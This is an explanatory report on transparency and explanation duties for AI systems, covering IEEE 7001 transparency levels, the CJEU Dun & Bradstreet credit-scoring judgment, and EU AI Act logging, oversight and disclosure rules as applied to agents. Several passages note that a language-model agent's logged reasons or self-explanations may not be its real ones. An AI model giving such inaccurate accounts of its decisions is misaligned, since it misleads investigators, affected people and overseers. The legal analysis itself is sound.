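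For each group, the draft sets levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5. Each level names something the system must have, and an assessor decides only whether it is demonstrably there. Winfield and colleagues give the example of nextVac, a fictional company designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. Suppose one of these robots hits a visitor's walking frame in a corridor. The levels for accident investigators, as they apply to robots, would provide:

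| Level | What the robot must have | What an investigator might learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records its surroundings for playback | The visitor came out of a ward three seconds before the collision |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements | The robot's sensor picked up the frame in time, but the wheels did not slow |
| 3 | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions | The robot decided to keep going |
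| 4 | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions | It had classified the frame as a curtain |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | The sensor readings, the decision and the movement line up on one timeline |

Each of these levels includes the ones below it. nextVac chooses level 3, reasoning that a cleaning robot has few behaviours and does not learn. After this accident, the investigator would know that the robot had decided to keep going but not why. They could probably find out by putting a walking frame in front of another robot. Finding the reason by testing would be much harder with a language-model agent, whose choices can depend on any detail in a long text. Level 4 would be more useful for such an agent, but the logged reason may not be the real one.

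For users, level 1 is a manual, level 2 is an interactive guide, level 3 is an answer to "why did you just do that?" and level 4 is an answer to "what would you do if…?" The draft leaves level 5 undefined. In 2021, levels 3 and 4 were beyond what robots could do. A language model can now answer both questions about almost anything, though its answers may be wrong. The draft defines transparency as honest information, so a false answer should not count, but an assessor who checks only that the robot answers would not notice the error.

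A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a suitable manual is enough for a robot to comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system is compliant, and want companies to report the level for each group. The draft leaves companies to decide what level a system such as a hospital robot should reach, based on an assessment of the harm it could do.

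### What a company must tell someone it has refused

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice settled much of what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

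A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. This did not explain why the phone company had turned her down.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told CK enough. The City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, so CK went to another court, which had to decide exactly what the company had to tell her. An expert advised that court that CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor and the ranges of data that were given the same value. To let her check this information, the company should also give her a list of scores it had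 calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice put more weight on whether CK could use the information. It held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation is meant to let people give their side and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must provide the explanation even if its calculation is complicated.

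Because of the words "actually applied", Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the assessment that led to the phone company's refusal, even if CK saw a different one.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose an applicant needs 60 points, has 54, and gets three points for each year at the same address. The company could say, "With two more years at your address, you would have been accepted." If the company's records show one year but the applicant has lived there for six, the applicant will see the mistake at once, which would be much harder with a 20-term formula.

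Like other contrastive explanations, this one could be true and still omit something important. If the formula also deducted ten points for the applicant's district, living elsewhere would have changed the result too, but the company might prefer to mention only the years. The judgment offers some protection because it requires that people be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must be able to understand how the company used those data.

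Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

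This arrangement also lets an authority that has the real formula check whether the explanation matches it. But somebody has to take the dispute that far. CK's dispute was about €10 a month, and more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and this one. The Court of Justice only interprets the law, so the court in Vienna still had to apply its answer to CK's case.

### Which duties in the AI Act apply now

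The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for companies that develop AI systems ("providers") and organisations that use them in their work ("deployers"). The strictest duties concern high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems that belong to regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

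| Article | Duty | Who it is for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Make high-risk systems able to log events automatically | People who monitor the system | Postponed |
| 13 | Supply instructions with high-risk systems | Deployers | Postponed |
| 14 | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | Human supervisors | Postponed |
| 50 | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | People who interact with it | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
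| 86 | Explain individual decisions | People affected by them | Not postponed, but may have little effect yet |

The postponed duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

Article 50 is the duty most likely to affect ordinary users of agents today. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers must make sure people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. One stated aim is to help people "calibrate their trust". The duty covers direct, two-way exchanges with people, but not communication between machines. If the teacher's agent phoned the aquarium to book, the person who answered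 would have to be told that it was an AI, but the duty wouldn't apply if the agent filled in a form that only software processed.

The Commission's guidelines also call for an agent to disclose who it is acting for, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The aquarium would then know whom to ask about a mistaken booking. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

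Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Deployers have to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless somebody has reviewed it or exercised editorial control. The review has to cover the substance, not just the spelling. People may trust labelled work less, as experiments on disclosure have found, but the Act makes no exception for that.

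Article 86 is less clear. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, people can ask a deployer to explain a decision that was based on an Annex III system's output and significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The deployer must explain what part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also covers decisions that are not fully automated, so it could help a job applicant whom a manager rejected on an AI system's advice. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

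The July regulation postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself, so a company could argue that no system yet meets the definition. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before those rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption also covers Article 86. Until December 2027, people who want an explanation therefore have a stronger claim under the GDPR, provided the decision was fully automated.

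### What the postponed duties will require

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor how a system operates. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the time of each use, the data that produced a match and the people who verified it. A provider of another kind of system could probably comply without recording the options an agent rejected or the exact text its model received, which investigators often need most.

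The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must give the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. For the invoice agent, 90% accuracy would not be enough if the provider knew that foreign currencies and credit notes caused most of the errors. (An invoice agent would not normally count as high-risk, so its provider could keep to the single figure.)

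The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that supervisors be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For biometric identification, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

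Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness of automation bias is the right target. A system's design and people's working conditions also cause the bias. Deployers control many of those conditions, but the duty falls mainly on providers. Approval fatigue supports this doubt, because a tired supervisor may know about automation bias and still not read the next request.

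### Whether anyone has to understand

These rules are fairly clear about who should receive information and what they should be able to do with it, but they seldom require evidence that people can do it. Under IEEE 7001, an assessor checks that a robot can answer "why". Under Article 14, a provider has to enable supervisors to interpret output. Neither has to show that people answer questions about the system correctly or catch its mistakes. The July regulation also weakened the duty to train staff. Companies must support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy".

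This caution is defensible, because a company cannot control how carefully each person reads, and a law that made it responsible for everyone's understanding would be impossible to satisfy. A company could still test an explanation on a sample of people before using it. A credit agency, for example, might show 100 people a refusal with the explanation and another 100 the refusal alone, then ask both groups which change would have reversed it. If 70 people answered correctly with the explanation and 40 without it, the explanation would have achieved half of the possible improvement. A company could test human oversight in a similar way, by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

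Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the AI Act refer to current research on automation bias. The delay in preparing these standards is one reason for the postponement, so the people drafting them still have time to include tests of this kind.

### Decisions that take many steps

The agents that ordered the gloves and the aquarium tickets would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even though the latex gloves could harm the nurse. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose decides whether it is high-risk, and Annex III does not list routine purchasing.

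The rules fit the agents they cover unevenly. Suppose a company uses an agent to recruit a bookkeeper. The agent reads 200 applications, removes applicants with less than three years' experience, searches for information about the rest, scores them and recommends ten for interview. According to Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines assess a complex or agentic system as a whole, so the company could not avoid the rules by treating each step as a separate, harmless program.

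The law on explanations is less helpful about the steps an agent takes. Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applicants, and the agent decides at the start to count only paid work. This rules out an applicant with five years' experience, three of them as a volunteer, before the agent scores anyone. If she asks why she wasn't invited to an interview, the company could truthfully explain how the agent scored applicants, but that wouldn't explain why she was rejected. She needs to know that the agent chose not to count volunteer work, and the company may not know this itself.

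The judgment in CK's case gives the company a sensible aim, which is to explain what was actually applied to the applicant without describing every step. But it gives no method for finding the step that mattered. The company could change the agent's choices one at a time and check whether the applicant gets an interview. With 12 choices of two options each, and each test repeated 20 times because the agent's output varies, this would take 240 runs. It would still miss cases where the result changes only when two choices change together, and the company could test only the choices it had noticed.

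Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a way to bring a system to a halt "in a safe state", which is easier to define for a machine than for an agent that acts on its own decisions. A supervisor can override a hiring recommendation before anyone acts on it, but stopping an agent that has already emailed rejections to half the applicants does not retract those emails. For an agent, the stop would have to come before each action that is hard to undo.

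Regulators have only begun to address agents. The July regulation lists "Agentic AI" among the emerging technologies for which assessment bodies can seek approval, and the European Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Frequent updates will also raise a question, because an older high-risk system loses its exemption when its design changes significantly. The recruitment agent might get a new underlying model every few months while its screens and instructions stay the same, and the company would have to decide whether that was a significant change.
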